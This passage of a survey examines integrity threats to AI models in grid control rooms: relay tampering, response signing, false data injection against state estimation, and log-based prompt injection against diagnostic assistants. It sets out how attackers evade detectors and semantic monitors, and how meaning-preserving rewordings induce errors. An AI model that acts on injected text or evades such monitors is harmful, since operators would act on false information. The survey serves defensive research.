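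The system has an optional second layer that could close both gaps. It encrypts the body of each message between the shim and the gateway, leaving only the routing information readable. The layer uses authenticated encryption, which makes any change to the encrypted text detectable, so it should protect prose as well as commands. But Luo and colleagues present it as a privacy protection and report no test with altered prose.

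A developer could also have the model give its answer as a tool call, for example to a display program that takes a quantity, a value, a unit and a time. The answer would then be part of *c*. An operator who read only those fields would be protected, but any explanation printed next to them would still be unsigned.

Signing the prose itself is the more obvious solution. In tests by Luo and colleagues, this method rejected every reply that an honest relay had reformatted. That is a serious problem for a public relay with many kinds of customers, but a company that runs its own relay can configure it to leave the text unchanged.

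*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that covers the whole response, including the prose, and is tied to the request the application sent. The application can require that the entire request stay unchanged, or name fields that a relay may add or alter. It can also require a signature, in which case a service that cannot provide one must return an error. If a company wants a trusted relay to edit messages, for example to remove personal data, the relay signs a receipt for its edit, and the application can follow the chain of receipts back to the original.

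AEX also deals with replies that arrive in pieces. Most chat programs show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a relay could mislead an operator by stopping early. "The outage can go ahead tomorrow unless the work on Path 66 overruns" means something else if it ends at "tomorrow". For each piece *i*, the system computes

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

where Hᵢ is a hash of the piece and its number, and ‖ joins two values together. The starting value, chain₀, comes from the request. The final value depends on every piece, their order and their number, and the provider signs that value at the end. A dispatcher who acts on the first half of a sentence gets no benefit from a check at the end, so a display for consequential answers should wait until the check has passed. Guan has tested AEX only as a prototype against simulated providers.

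*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, proposes a third design. The provider signs the exact text of the answer together with the model's name and the time, but not the request. The draft recommends accepting a signature for up to an hour. Because the signature is not tied to the question, a relay could, within that hour, answer a question about line B with the genuine, signed answer about line A. Flores acknowledges that the draft does not detect this substitution.

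### Relays in attested hardware, and no relay

All three signature schemes depend on the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system, AEGIS, that needs no help from the provider and prevents the relay operator from reading or changing messages. It puts the part of the relay that handles unencrypted text inside an *enclave*, a section of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. Billing, user accounts and the choice of provider account stay outside the enclave.

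The user needs to know which program runs in the enclave. The relay's operator publishes the source code. The user, or someone the user trusts, reads it, builds the program and records a hash of the result, called the measurement. At the start of each session, a small program on the user's computer sends the enclave a random number. The hardware returns a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains the measurement of the running program, the random number, and a hash of the certificate that secures the connection. The user's computer sends the question only if all three are correct.

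The enclave then forwards the question and the answer byte for byte, so the protection covers prose, tool calls and data. It sends messages only to destinations fixed in the audited program. AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short message, about 2 of which come from the enclave. It adds 183 milliseconds to a 4 MB message.

Users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever read the code. The trusted part is only 851 lines long, so a careful reading is realistic. In a small trial, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it, of which Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The paper leaves physical attacks on the hardware out of scope, although researchers have broken other enclaves that way. The relay's owner can still see the size and timing of messages.

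The enclave protects a message only until it forwards the message. One of the three services that Xie and colleagues connected to AEGIS was OpenRouter, which is itself a relay, so another company could still have read and changed the text on that route. Phala's *attested routing* documentation describes a commercial gateway that can avoid this. If a user requires verification, the gateway returns an error instead of sending the question to a service it can't verify.

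The simplest alternative to a relay is to connect directly to the provider. Ordinary HTTPS then runs from the application to the company that operates the model, and no third party holds the text in between. A control room that uses one model from one provider loses little by connecting directly. It gives up automatic switching to a second provider, the single bill, and the relay's central record of questions and answers, though the application can keep its own record.

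A direct connection protects the answer in transit but leaves no proof of what the provider sent. If an operator switches out the wrong line and blames the assistant, an investigator has only the company's own log, which someone may have edited. A stored signature on the answer would prove what the provider sent.

| Method | Protects the prose | Ties the answer to the question | Needs the provider's help | Leaves proof for later |
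|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c (Luo and colleagues) | No, except perhaps with the optional encryption | Yes, by session and turn | Yes | For actions only |
| AEX (Guan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance Seal (Flores) | Yes | No | Yes | Of the answer, not the question |
| AEGIS (Xie and colleagues) | Yes | Within the live session | No | No |
| Direct connection | Yes | Within the live session | No | No |

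For an operator who mainly reads answers, a direct connection or an attested relay is the better choice at present.

### Whether providers sign their answers

No major provider was known to sign its responses by October 2026. In April, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that enforced the integrity of messages between the user and the model. Flores wrote in August that he knew of no provider that signed its responses, and Crosley wrote in October that providers had yet to introduce signed responses. There is at least one small exception, EigenLabs' service EigenAI. The company's *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every response that covers the model's name, the prompt and the output.

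Signing responses uses old cryptography and takes little computation, so the obstacles are operational. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asks for signed responses. Another replies that the company runs thousands of servers in many data centres, some of them outsourced, where a secret key would be hard to protect. The first user suggests a separate signing service, which would keep the key off those servers.

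The same reply includes the question of why using signatures would earn OpenAI more money than not using them. This is probably the harder problem, since the provider would bear the cost and most of the benefit would go to people who reach it through someone else's relay. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that detection alone isn't enough and that a workable defence has to suit the interests of users, relays and providers and bring some immediate benefit at each stage of its introduction.

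### What a valid signature leaves open

Even if a provider signed every word, its signatures would prove only what it received and what it sent. In the load example, a browser extension changes "real-time load" to "historical load" before the question reaches the shim. The shim receives only the altered question and signs it. The gateway verifies that signature, the model correctly reports yesterday's 37,900 MW, and the provider signs the answer. On the operator's computer, the answer matches the question that the shim sent, so every check passes. AEGIS or a direct connection would deliver the same altered question.

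How much of the path is protected therefore depends on where the first signature is made. A shim behind a browser protects only the path between the shim and the gateway, in both directions. A dedicated application could sign the question as the operator presses Enter.

An answer that came from the model may still be false, since the model may have made a mistake or worked from a false reading. Guan states that AEX neither shows that an output is true nor rules out that the provider added hidden instructions to the prompt.

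A signature may not establish which model wrote the answer. Flores points out that a provider can sign a false model name and the signature will still be valid. The customer would have lasting evidence that the provider made the claim, but not that the claim was false. Attested hardware doesn't fully solve this either. Phala tells its customers that its evidence does not generally prove which model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) produced a response.

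The wording on the screen should reflect these limits. Flores recommends that software say who issued a validly signed answer without suggesting that the answer is correct or safe. "Sent by the provider at 14:02, unchanged" would be accurate, but a green tick next to "Verified" could lead a dispatcher to trust the 37,900 MW figure.

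## A correct question answered from false data

An operator can read a false answer even when nobody has tampered with the question or the answer. Suppose an intruder has lowered the meter readings, so the measurement database shows a load of 37,900 MW when the real load is 41,200 MW. A dispatcher asks for the real-time load, the question reaches the model unchanged, and the model correctly reports the database figure. Only the fourth requirement, that the content is true, has failed, and a signature on the answer would still be valid.

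### Whether this counts as semantic divergence

The 2023 definition supports both answers. In it, Ruan and colleagues explain the model's "input data" as the meaning of the query. But an assistant's input also includes the readings it fetches, so someone who falsifies them has altered its input data in the ordinary sense. The harm is the same too, since an operator decides based on wrong information. Strict data validation, one of the article's remedies, also suits false readings better than it suits a reworded question.

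But the gloss and the article's only example both concern the query. Ruan and colleagues discuss false data injection under privacy, where they warn that an attacker could question the model to get the operating details needed to plan such an attack. They evidently regarded it as a separate, older threat. The broad reading would also cover cases in which the language model makes no difference, since falsified meter readings would equally mislead a dispatcher using an ordinary display.

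On the narrow reading, false data that leaves the model's task unchanged can make the answer untrue, but it is not a semantic divergence attack. This reading is more useful because the two problems need different defences. Comparing *q′* with *q* reveals a changed question, but here the two are identical, so the comparison would not reveal the false data.

### False data injection against state estimation

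Power engineers knew of this problem long before they had language models. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker can falsify meter readings without triggering the standard check on them.

A control centre has more readings than it strictly needs, and it calculates the state of the grid that fits all of them best. Engineers call this state estimation. In its simplified, linear form, the model is

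*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the list of unknown state variables (usually voltage angles), and *e* is the list of meter errors. The matrix *H* relates the two lists and depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The best estimate is

*x̂* = (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀWz*

where *W* gives more weight to more precise meters. The control centre then works out what the meters should have shown if *x̂* were right, which is *Hx̂*, and subtracts this from the actual readings. The difference, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the residual. If its length ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad. Engineers set τ so that ordinary meter errors rarely exceed it.

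Now suppose an attacker adds a list of changes *a* to the readings and wants to shift the estimate by *c*. The attacker chooses *a* = *Hc*. Putting *z* + *Hc* into the formula for the estimate gives *x̂* + *c*, so the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

This is the old residual, so if the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too.

In an example with invented numbers, two lines leave a substation and carry 100 MW and 50 MW. Each has a meter, and a third meter measures the total of 150 MW. An attacker who lowers only the first reading, to 70 MW, leaves readings of 70, 50 and 150, which don't add up. With equal weights, the best fit is 80 and 60 MW, each reading differs from the fit by 10 MW, and the residual has a length of about 17 MW. With meters accurate to 1 MW, that would set off the alarm. A more careful attacker chooses *c* = (−30, 0), which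 gives *a* = *Hc* = (−30, 0, −30) and changes the readings to 70, 50 and 120. The test checks whether the readings agree with one another, and these add up exactly, so the residual is zero even though the estimate for the first line is 30 MW too low.

The attacker has to know *H* and control every meter whose reading must change. In simulations on a test grid with 1,122 meters, shifting one state variable by a chosen amount required control of 10 meters in most cases. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in the journal version of the paper, add that neither condition is easy to meet. A grid's layout changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre knows it. Many meters are also inside protected substations. The linear model is less accurate for large grids, which may limit the effect of an attack based on it.

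*Impacts of Bad Data on the PMU based Line Outage Detection* (2015) points out that a control centre forecasts its load and would doubt false data that strayed too far from the forecast. A false drop in load of 3,300 MW would probably stand out, but one of 200 MW might go unnoticed and would still raise the apparent margin in the load example from 300 to 500 MW.

Ruan and colleagues worry that a language-model assistant could give an attacker operating details that are otherwise hard to get. *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Five models received data on utilities' meters and instructions to release only summaries. All five refused a direct request for the data in all 100 trials, but disclosed it in all 100 trials of a more cunning request. However, the data consisted of meter counts, which would not be enough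 to reconstruct *H*.

### The smart-grid tests of 2024

The same paper contains an early test of what Li, Yang and Sun call bad data injection on language models. Each model had to read 423 labelled short news messages and decide whether each one reported an incident at a renewable energy facility, such as a broken turbine blade. The researchers added a sentence to the end of each message telling the model to answer "yes", answer "no", or reverse its answer. As in χmera, the attacker could change the input but not see the output. The table shows the share of messages that each model classified correctly.

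| Model | No attack | Told to answer "yes" | Told to answer "no" | Told to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 47.7% | 52.2% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 48.9% | 52.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3 | 88.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 90.1% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 35.0% |

All the models scored the same under the "no" attack because they answered "no" to every message, and about 52.2% of the messages did not report an incident. This hid every incident. The "yes" attack worked almost as well, although Gemini 2.0 still answered correctly for roughly 49 of the 221 messages without an incident. The models were worse at reversing their answers. If GPT-4 had reversed every answer, its accuracy would have fallen to 6.2%, but it fell only to 43.4%.

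These attacks added an instruction that changed the model's task, so they are semantic divergence attacks by the first route. Despite their name, they injected no false data about any turbine. All five models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on a 2026 model. The result would probably depend on whether the model received the news message as the user's own text or as a retrieved document.

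### Log entries written by outsiders

An attacker's false explanation can be more effective than an order. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, first posted in August 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026) reports attacks on assistants that diagnose faults in computer systems. These assistants read telemetry, which consists of logs (text records of events), metrics (measurements over time) and traces (the path of each request through the system). They then name a cause and propose a fix, which an engineer or another program carries out.

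The attacker in this study is an outsider who can only use the company's public website. Websites log failed requests in detail because engineers need to know what went wrong. The log includes what the visitor entered, such as the address of a missing page or the name of a nonexistent user they tried to follow. Anyone can write a sentence into the log by putting it in a request that fails. The attacker wrote text that blamed the errors on a plausible but false cause and suggested a harmful remedy. On a simulated social network, 120 such requests left 29 pieces of telemetry containing the text. The large number of errors also set off the alert that started the assistant.

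Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with three applications, two assistant designs, two models and three harmful remedies: installing software from the attacker's source, downgrading to a version with known security flaws, and weakening a security setting. The assistant proposed the attacker's remedy in 90% of trials on average. The rate was 97% for the social network, 92% for an online shop and 82% for a hotel booking site, where the only telemetry an outsider could reach garbled the attacker's text. The paper also reports 13 failures in the hotel site's 60 trials, which would make its rate 78%. GPT-4o proposed the attacker's remedy in 96% of trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%. No engineers took part, so the study does not show how many would have accepted the advice.

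The assistant's task, finding a cause and a fix, never changed, so on the narrow reading this is false data and not semantic divergence. The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections that told the assistant to drop its task. None succeeded, and in just over half of those runs the assistant identified the text as malicious. In χmera, orders had worked better than false facts, but there the text was in the user's own message.

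Two commercial-grade detectors designed to find injected instructions, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, flagged none of the false explanations. A third such detector, DataSentinel, flagged 15%. The assistants also made the false explanations more convincing. In one run, the assistant looked up the exact version of the company's web server and added it to the diagnosis, so an engineer reading the report would see a correct internal detail that the attacker had never supplied.

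### Removing the outsiders' text

Before the assistant reads the logs, Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the text that outsiders could have written. During setup, the company attacks its own system with a harmless marker word in place of the attacker's sentence. It then searches all its telemetry for the marker to find the places where an outsider can write. For each place, the software creates a template that separates the outsider's text from the rest of the entry. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

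When the assistant later requests a log, the software replaces each piece of text written by outsiders with a neutral label. If someone tries to log in with a paragraph of false advice as the username and fails, the assistant sees a failed login by "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the assistant can still see that one user failed to log in forty times. Engineers can still read the original log.

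AIOpsShield blocked every attack when the researchers ran them again. It also did little harm to normal work. When there was no attack, an assistant solved 17 of 36 test runs with the shield and 18 without it. But all these runs involved either a wrongly configured port or a missing database account, and diagnosing those faults doesn't require knowing what a visitor typed. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the booking system, the shield would hide the evidence the assistant needed.

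The defence depends on how thoroughly the company searches during setup. The company has an advantage because it knows its own code and the attacker usually doesn't. But a software update can add new log entries, so the company would have to repeat the search after each update. The shield also doesn't change the numbers. In the tests, more than 100 failed requests within a minute triggered an alert. An outsider can cause those failures at will, and the count would then be accurate but reflect the attacker's requests rather than a fault.

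### Labelling data by who could have written it

The marker test sorts data by who *could* have written it, which is safer than sorting by who appears to have written it. A failed login with the user name "admin" shows only that somebody typed "admin". *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) applies the same idea to cloud storage logs. The cloud provider generates some fields itself but copies others, such as file names and the description of the visitor's browser, exactly as the visitor sent them. The paper's assistant groups events using only the fields the provider generates.

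Measurements need such labels as well. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, notes that readings from solar installations reach grid operators through the cloud services of manufacturers and other intermediaries. In 2025, researchers disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the equipment and cloud platforms of three major manufacturers. A grid company might sort its data like this:

| Data | Who could have written it | Treatment |
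|---|---|---|
| Time and error code added by the company's server | The company's own software | Use as evidence |
| Name or address in a failed web request | Anyone on the internet | Replace with a neutral label |
| Description in a maintenance ticket | A contractor, or anyone with the contractor's password | Show as the contractor's statement |
| Output of a solar installation | Its owner, the manufacturer, or an intruder at either | Compare with a separate meter |

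Writing these labels into the model's prompt is not enough. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an email whose text imitates the punctuation that separates records. The email program treats it as one message from the attacker, but the model reads it as two, the second apparently from a trusted colleague. Across six models, this kind of forgery succeeded in 31% to 43% of attempts with JSON, a common data format, and in 33% to 100% with web pages. Under strong defences for agents, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

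The usual precaution is to "escape" the attacker's punctuation, which means marking it as plain text. A conventional program then treats it as plain text, but Choi and colleagues found that models often treat it as real punctuation anyway. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend shortening visitors' text, escaping it, and enclosing it between markers. The finding casts doubt on part of this protection, which they specified but did not build.

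The software around the model should therefore keep the labels where neither the model nor the attacker can change them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends attaching a label when a tool returns data and ignoring any statement about origin inside the data itself. The label must also be kept when the assistant summarises what it has read. The paper cites experiments in which 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a claim but lost the limits its source had placed on its use. If a summary mixes trusted and untrusted material, the cautious rule is to treat all of it as untrusted. Under that rule, an assistant that summarises often would soon have no trusted material left, so the paper suggests summarising the two kinds separately.

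### Comparing the data with independent evidence

Labels show which data an attacker could have falsified, but not whether anyone did. Checking the format and age of data catches some falsifications. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the source and age of retrieved documents and checking that each field returned by a tool has the expected type and length. A load field that accepts only a number cannot contain a sentence of false advice, and a time stamp shows when a reading is from yesterday. Neither check stops a false number with today's date, and querying the database again would return the same number.

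Comparing several streams of events helps only if they have different origins. In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the logs, metrics and traces could all show a burst of errors, because the same requests produced all three. A record of changes to the company's software would be better evidence, since visitors to the website cannot write to it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant retrieves recent changes before it queries the telemetry. If a log entry attributes the errors to a new software version but nobody has installed one for months, the entry is suspect. Pasquini and colleagues did not test this comparison.

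For physical measurements, the best evidence comes from Xia's simulations of a local grid with 26 solar installations. Someone asks to let several installations export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A checking program predicts the new voltage and approves the request if the predicted voltage is below 1.05 times the nominal value. The attacker falsifies the installations' readings. The language-model agent that makes the request and the program that checks it both rely on those readings, so they can agree and both be wrong.

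Xia's solution takes the present voltage from smart meters that the attacker does not control, at the points where the change should raise the voltage most. It approves a request only if, at each point,

*y* + Δ*v̂* ≤ *V*max + τ

where *y* is the smart-meter reading, Δ*v̂* is the predicted rise, *V*max is the limit, and τ is a small tolerance. Suppose the true voltage is 1.045, the false data puts it at 1.030, and the predicted rise is 0.010. The ordinary check arrives at 1.040 and approves. The smart meter gives 1.055, so with a tolerance below 0.005 the new check refuses.

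Xia tested 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the limit. Under attack, an ordinary check that included tests for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. The check with independent meters approved 3.1%, but it also rejected 22% of safe requests, all within 1% of the limit.

In Xia's tests, independent readings stopped more unsafe requests when a separate check applied them directly to the decision than when the state estimator combined them with the false readings. The estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the separate check approved 8%, at the same rate of false rejections. The estimator looks for the best compromise among all its readings, so a few true ones have limited influence. When Xia let the attacker adapt to each method, the estimator approved 78% of unsafe requests, and the separate check still approved 20%, even after an amendment that closed one loophole.

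Xia also put Claude models in the role of the agent making the request. The models often compared the estimate with the smart meters without being told to, but a planted note or an error in the grid's records could still lead them to approve unsafe requests. When they had the independent check as a tool, they used it in 93% to 100% of cases. Making the check compulsory did not reduce unsafe approvals further, because the remaining ones came from the check's own mistakes.

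## Monitors that compare the answer with the question

Signatures require the provider's cooperation, and the check that worked best on false readings required a second set of meters. A program that only reads the text and raises an alarm when an answer does not fit its question would be much easier to install. Ruan and colleagues recommended monitoring the model's inputs and outputs but did not describe a method.

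Such a monitor can detect only mismatches between the texts it has. If it runs next to the model and compares *q′* with *a*, it finds no mismatch in the load example, because *q′* is a request for the historical load and *a* correctly gives it. The monitor must also receive *q* by a route the attacker doesn't control. It can then compare *q* with *q′* or with the displayed answer *a′*.

The comparison with *a′* could cover both routes of attack at once, but at best it can catch an answer about the wrong subject, place or day, and only if the answer states that detail. If the operator asked for the real-time load, "37,900 MW" and "41,200 MW" fit the question equally well, and reading them more carefully won't show which is true.

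### Four signals

The simplest signal is embedding similarity. Using an embedding model φ, the monitor computes

1 − cos(φ(*q*), φ(*a*)),

which is near 0 when the texts are similar. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a paper on hallucination in systems that retrieve documents, uses the same idea to compare an answer with the closest retrieved document. The score mainly reflects whether two texts share a subject. "The real-time load is the demand on the grid at this moment" is very similar to the dispatcher's question and is useless as an answer. "41,200 MW" looks nothing like the question and is exactly what the dispatcher wanted.

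Divergence metrics combine several distances between the question and the answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) uses

EmbedDiv(*q*, *a*) = 0.4*D*cos + 0.2*D*euc + 0.2*D*angle + 0.2*D*JS

where the terms are the cosine distance, the straight-line distance, the angle between the embeddings, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The mixture is less varied than it looks. If the embeddings have length 1, as they often do, the straight-line distance is √(2 − 2cos) and the angle is arccos(cos), so the first three terms always rank answers in the same order.

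Entailment is a stricter test. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and a small language model can estimate the probability that it does. A question asserts nothing, so monitors usually test the answer against the evidence. For an answer with sentences *rⱼ* and retrieved documents *d*, *The Semantic Illusion* computes

1 − minⱼ max over *d* of P(*d* entails *rⱼ*).

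Each sentence's support comes from the document that best supports it, and the score is one minus the lowest support in the answer. If an answer has two sentences, with support of 0.95 and 0.20, the score is 0.80, so a true sentence can't offset an invented one. In the load example, though, the evidence is yesterday's reading, which the assistant fetched for the altered question, and it fully supports the answer.

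Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023. As *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) explains, two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. If *p*(*Cᵢ*) is the total probability of group *i*, the semantic entropy is

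SE = −Σ *p*(*Cᵢ*) log *p*(*Cᵢ*).

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, where "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" count as the same answer. Suppose these have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and "Lyon" has 0.2. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an entropy of 0.50. Without grouping, the entropy would be 1.03, because the calculation would count differences in wording as uncertainty.

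An altered question often has a definite answer. If the model were asked ten times for yesterday's load, it would output "37,900 MW" ten times, and the semantic entropy would be 0. The χmera uncertainty detector had similar trouble with false facts. Some errors are stable even without an attacker. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates "flickering" hallucinations, where repeated answers disagree, from "ghost" hallucinations, where they mostly agree. Two other measures of variation, one based on words and one on embeddings, also gave a stronger signal for flickering hallucinations with every model and dataset.

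Researchers developed all these scores to detect hallucination. The *Black-Box* paper, for example, compared semantic entropy with its own method on 5,949 questions from HotpotQA and 3,610 from NQ-open, with no attacker involved. A score's accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to how well it works on altered questions that the model answers correctly.

### A reversed claim, a dropped condition and a changed date

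Suppose the correct answer is "Crews can disconnect line A on 4 May if line B is running." The table compares this sentence with four other versions. Similarity is the cosine between word counts, which is cruder than comparing embeddings but can be calculated by hand.

| Version | Change | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Crews cannot disconnect line A on 4 May if line B is running. | Reversed claim | 0.93 |
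| Crews can disconnect line A on 4 May. | Dropped condition | 0.82 |
| Crews can disconnect line A on 5 May if line B is running. | Changed date | 0.93 |
| With line B running, an outage of line A is possible on 4 May. | None, only reworded | 0.71 |

Any threshold low enough to accept the harmless rewording also accepts the three dangerous versions. A trained embedding model recognises rewordings much better than word counts do, but the tests of semantic caches showed that one wrong name or number still changes an embedding very little.

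An entailment test handles these cases better in principle. The reversed claim and the changed date fail it in both directions, but the dropped condition fails in only one. If crews can disconnect line A in any case, they can do so while line B is running, so the shortened sentence entails the original, but not the reverse. A monitor therefore has to test both directions.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) tested several such checks against deliberate changes. In the experiments, ten language-model agents judge a claim about the climate, and two work for an attacker. The first set of attacks includes reversed claims, deleted qualifications such as "in most cases", false causes, and invented dates or numbers. Xu and Ounis trained an embedding model on changes of this kind, and it reached an AUC of 99.5% on a controlled set in which the attacks supported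 a different verdict. They give no separate score for each kind of change.

The same embedding model did far worse when the attackers kept the honest verdict, cited real evidence and corrupted only the reasoning. One version, a scope shift, alters a time span, a quantifier or the strength of a causal claim. The other replaces the argument with one the evidence doesn't support. The table gives the AUC and, in brackets, the share of attacks caught when the check also flags 5% of honest answers.

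| Check | Scope shift | Replaced reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance from the other answers | 62–63% (0–2%) | 72–74% (6–8%) |
| Word overlap with the other answers | 87–90% (38–40%) | 96–98% (68–80%) |
| Overlap in cited evidence | 57% (0%) | 55–61% (0%) |
| Entailment model looking for contradictions | 65% (25%) | 65% (5%) |
| GPT-4o as judge | 78–81% (10–30%) | 86–88% (40–50%) |

The ranges cover plain attacks and attacks that imitate the honest agents' style. The first three rows come from 200 attacks, but the last two come from only 40, so the judge's ranking is uncertain. A 2026 model would also probably be a better judge than GPT-4o.

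Embedding distance failed because honest answers differed more from one another than from the attacks. In a pilot with ten claims, a tenth of the honest answers lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre of their group, while the typical attack lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. A threshold that accepts 90% of honest answers therefore also accepts more than half of the attacks.

The strong result for word overlap is hard to apply to a control room. The check compares each answer with the words that more than half of the other agents used, but a dispatcher usually gets one answer. The attackers also wrote whole passages, which differed from the honest ones in many places. A relay that changed a single word in an honest answer would barely change the overlap. Xu and Ounis acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the check by reusing the honest vocabulary and changing how the words relate. The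 sentence "Line A is running and line B is out" keeps exactly the same words when A and B are swapped.

The entailment model may have done poorly because it checked for contradictions. A claim that changes from "some" to "most" can go beyond the evidence without contradicting it. The GPT-4o judge instead scored how well the evidence supported each assertion. It had a higher AUC on both kinds of attack, though it is also a far more capable model.

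In another experiment, a hypothetical auditor had only a stored embedding of the committee's reasoning and had to separate 150 faithful restatements from 200 altered ones. The AUC was 77% for replaced reasoning and 62% for scope shifts. A faithful paraphrase and a scope shift look alike because both change the wording but keep the verdict and the evidence. Telling them apart requires understanding words of quantity, time and possibility. Changing "tomorrow" to "today" in the query about Path 66 is this kind of change.

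Restricting the form of the answer makes honest answers more alike. When Xu and Ounis replaced free prose with answers of at most six words, the typical honest answer's distance from the centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while the attacks stayed at about 0.68. The embedding check caught 50% of the attacks, up from 38%, but these attacks were cruder than in the earlier tests. Word overlap had caught 81% in free prose. The test covered only eight claims, and the honest answers were so nearly identical that a plain text comparison would have worked as well as an embedding. This is another reason for control rooms to put the quantity, value, unit and time in separate fields. A program can then check whether the date of the reading is the date the operator asked about, without estimating similarity.

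### Rewordings that keep the meaning

An attacker can also keep the meaning of the question and look for a wording that the model answers incorrectly. *SECA* (NeurIPS 2025) starts from questions such as the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*. Asking which number gives 24 when doubled is the same problem in different words, while changing the equation to 24 = 3*p* creates a different problem by altering one character. Similar wording is therefore a bad test of whether two questions are equivalent.

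SECA treats the attack as an optimisation problem. For an original question *x₀* and a chosen wrong answer *y*\*, it looks for the rewording *x* that maximises

log P(*y*\* | *x*), subject to SE(*x*, *x₀*) = 1.

SE is 1 if a second language model judges the two questions equivalent and 0 otherwise. That model checks, among other things, that each question entails the other, that the rewording neither adds nor omits information, and that the correct answer is the same. A separate model writes the candidate rewordings, and the search keeps those that pass the check and make the wrong answer more likely.

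The test used 347 multiple-choice questions in 16 subjects. The seven target models favoured the correct answer to every question in its original wording. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation at least once in 30 tries. For a fair baseline, the original wording also got 30 tries.

| Model | Original wording | SECA rewording |
|---|---|---|
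| Llama-3-3B | 48% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano made errors on the original questions less than 10% of the time in most subjects, and the rewordings raised the error rate by at least 20 percentage points in most subjects. All the models are small or old by 2026 standards, and the researchers left testing of models that reason before they answer for future work.

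The paper reports almost no errors of equivalence, but the model that checked for them had also selected the rewordings. Two human annotators were stricter, and judged only 77% and 68% of the pairs that the checker accepted to be equivalent. Some of SECA's successes may therefore be questions whose meaning had changed. The published figures fit a sample of 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31, the first annotator 24 and the second 21. Used as a monitor on this sample, the checker would have raised no false alarms by either annotator's judgment, but it would have caught only 75% of the pairs that the first considered different and 68% of those that the second did.

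Wang and Huang (2026), in *Dive into Ambiguity*, produce similar errors without access to the model's probabilities. Their program repeatedly rewrites a question, making bolder changes as the candidates grow more alike, and tries to preserve the original intent. After 20 attempts, the most effective search made GPT-4.1 answer 27% of the questions wrongly, compared with 18% for a version that chose its direction at random. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59% and 53%. The small differences suggest that trying many wordings contributes more to the effect than choosing them cleverly.

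Some assistants rewrite a question before answering it, to make it clearer. This step, called prompt optimisation, gives an attacker a natural place to hide a rewording. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, describe an attack that replaces verbs and plural nouns with near-synonyms while keeping a similarity score of at least 0.80. In one arithmetic problem about a hotel, "works" becomes "is employed" and some "rooms" become "accommodations", but the sum is the same. They define the attack success rate as

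1 − *A*attack/*A*clean,

where the two *A*s are the model's accuracy with and without the attack. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 47.5% to 15.0%, a success rate of 68%. On SQuAD, a reading test, it fell from 54.5% to 43.5%, a success rate of 20%.

These rates deserve less trust than SECA's. The paper presents the attack as one on prompt optimisers but doesn't name any that it tested. It states that each model answered 1,000 questions per dataset, but every GSM8K accuracy in the main results is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 questions. If so, the attack's 91% success rate on GPT-4 means that the model went from 11 correct answers to one. The instructions also required the models to give a number without any working, which probably explains the low starting accuracy and makes the answers easy to change. The study has no baseline for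 how many answers would change if the models answered the original questions again.

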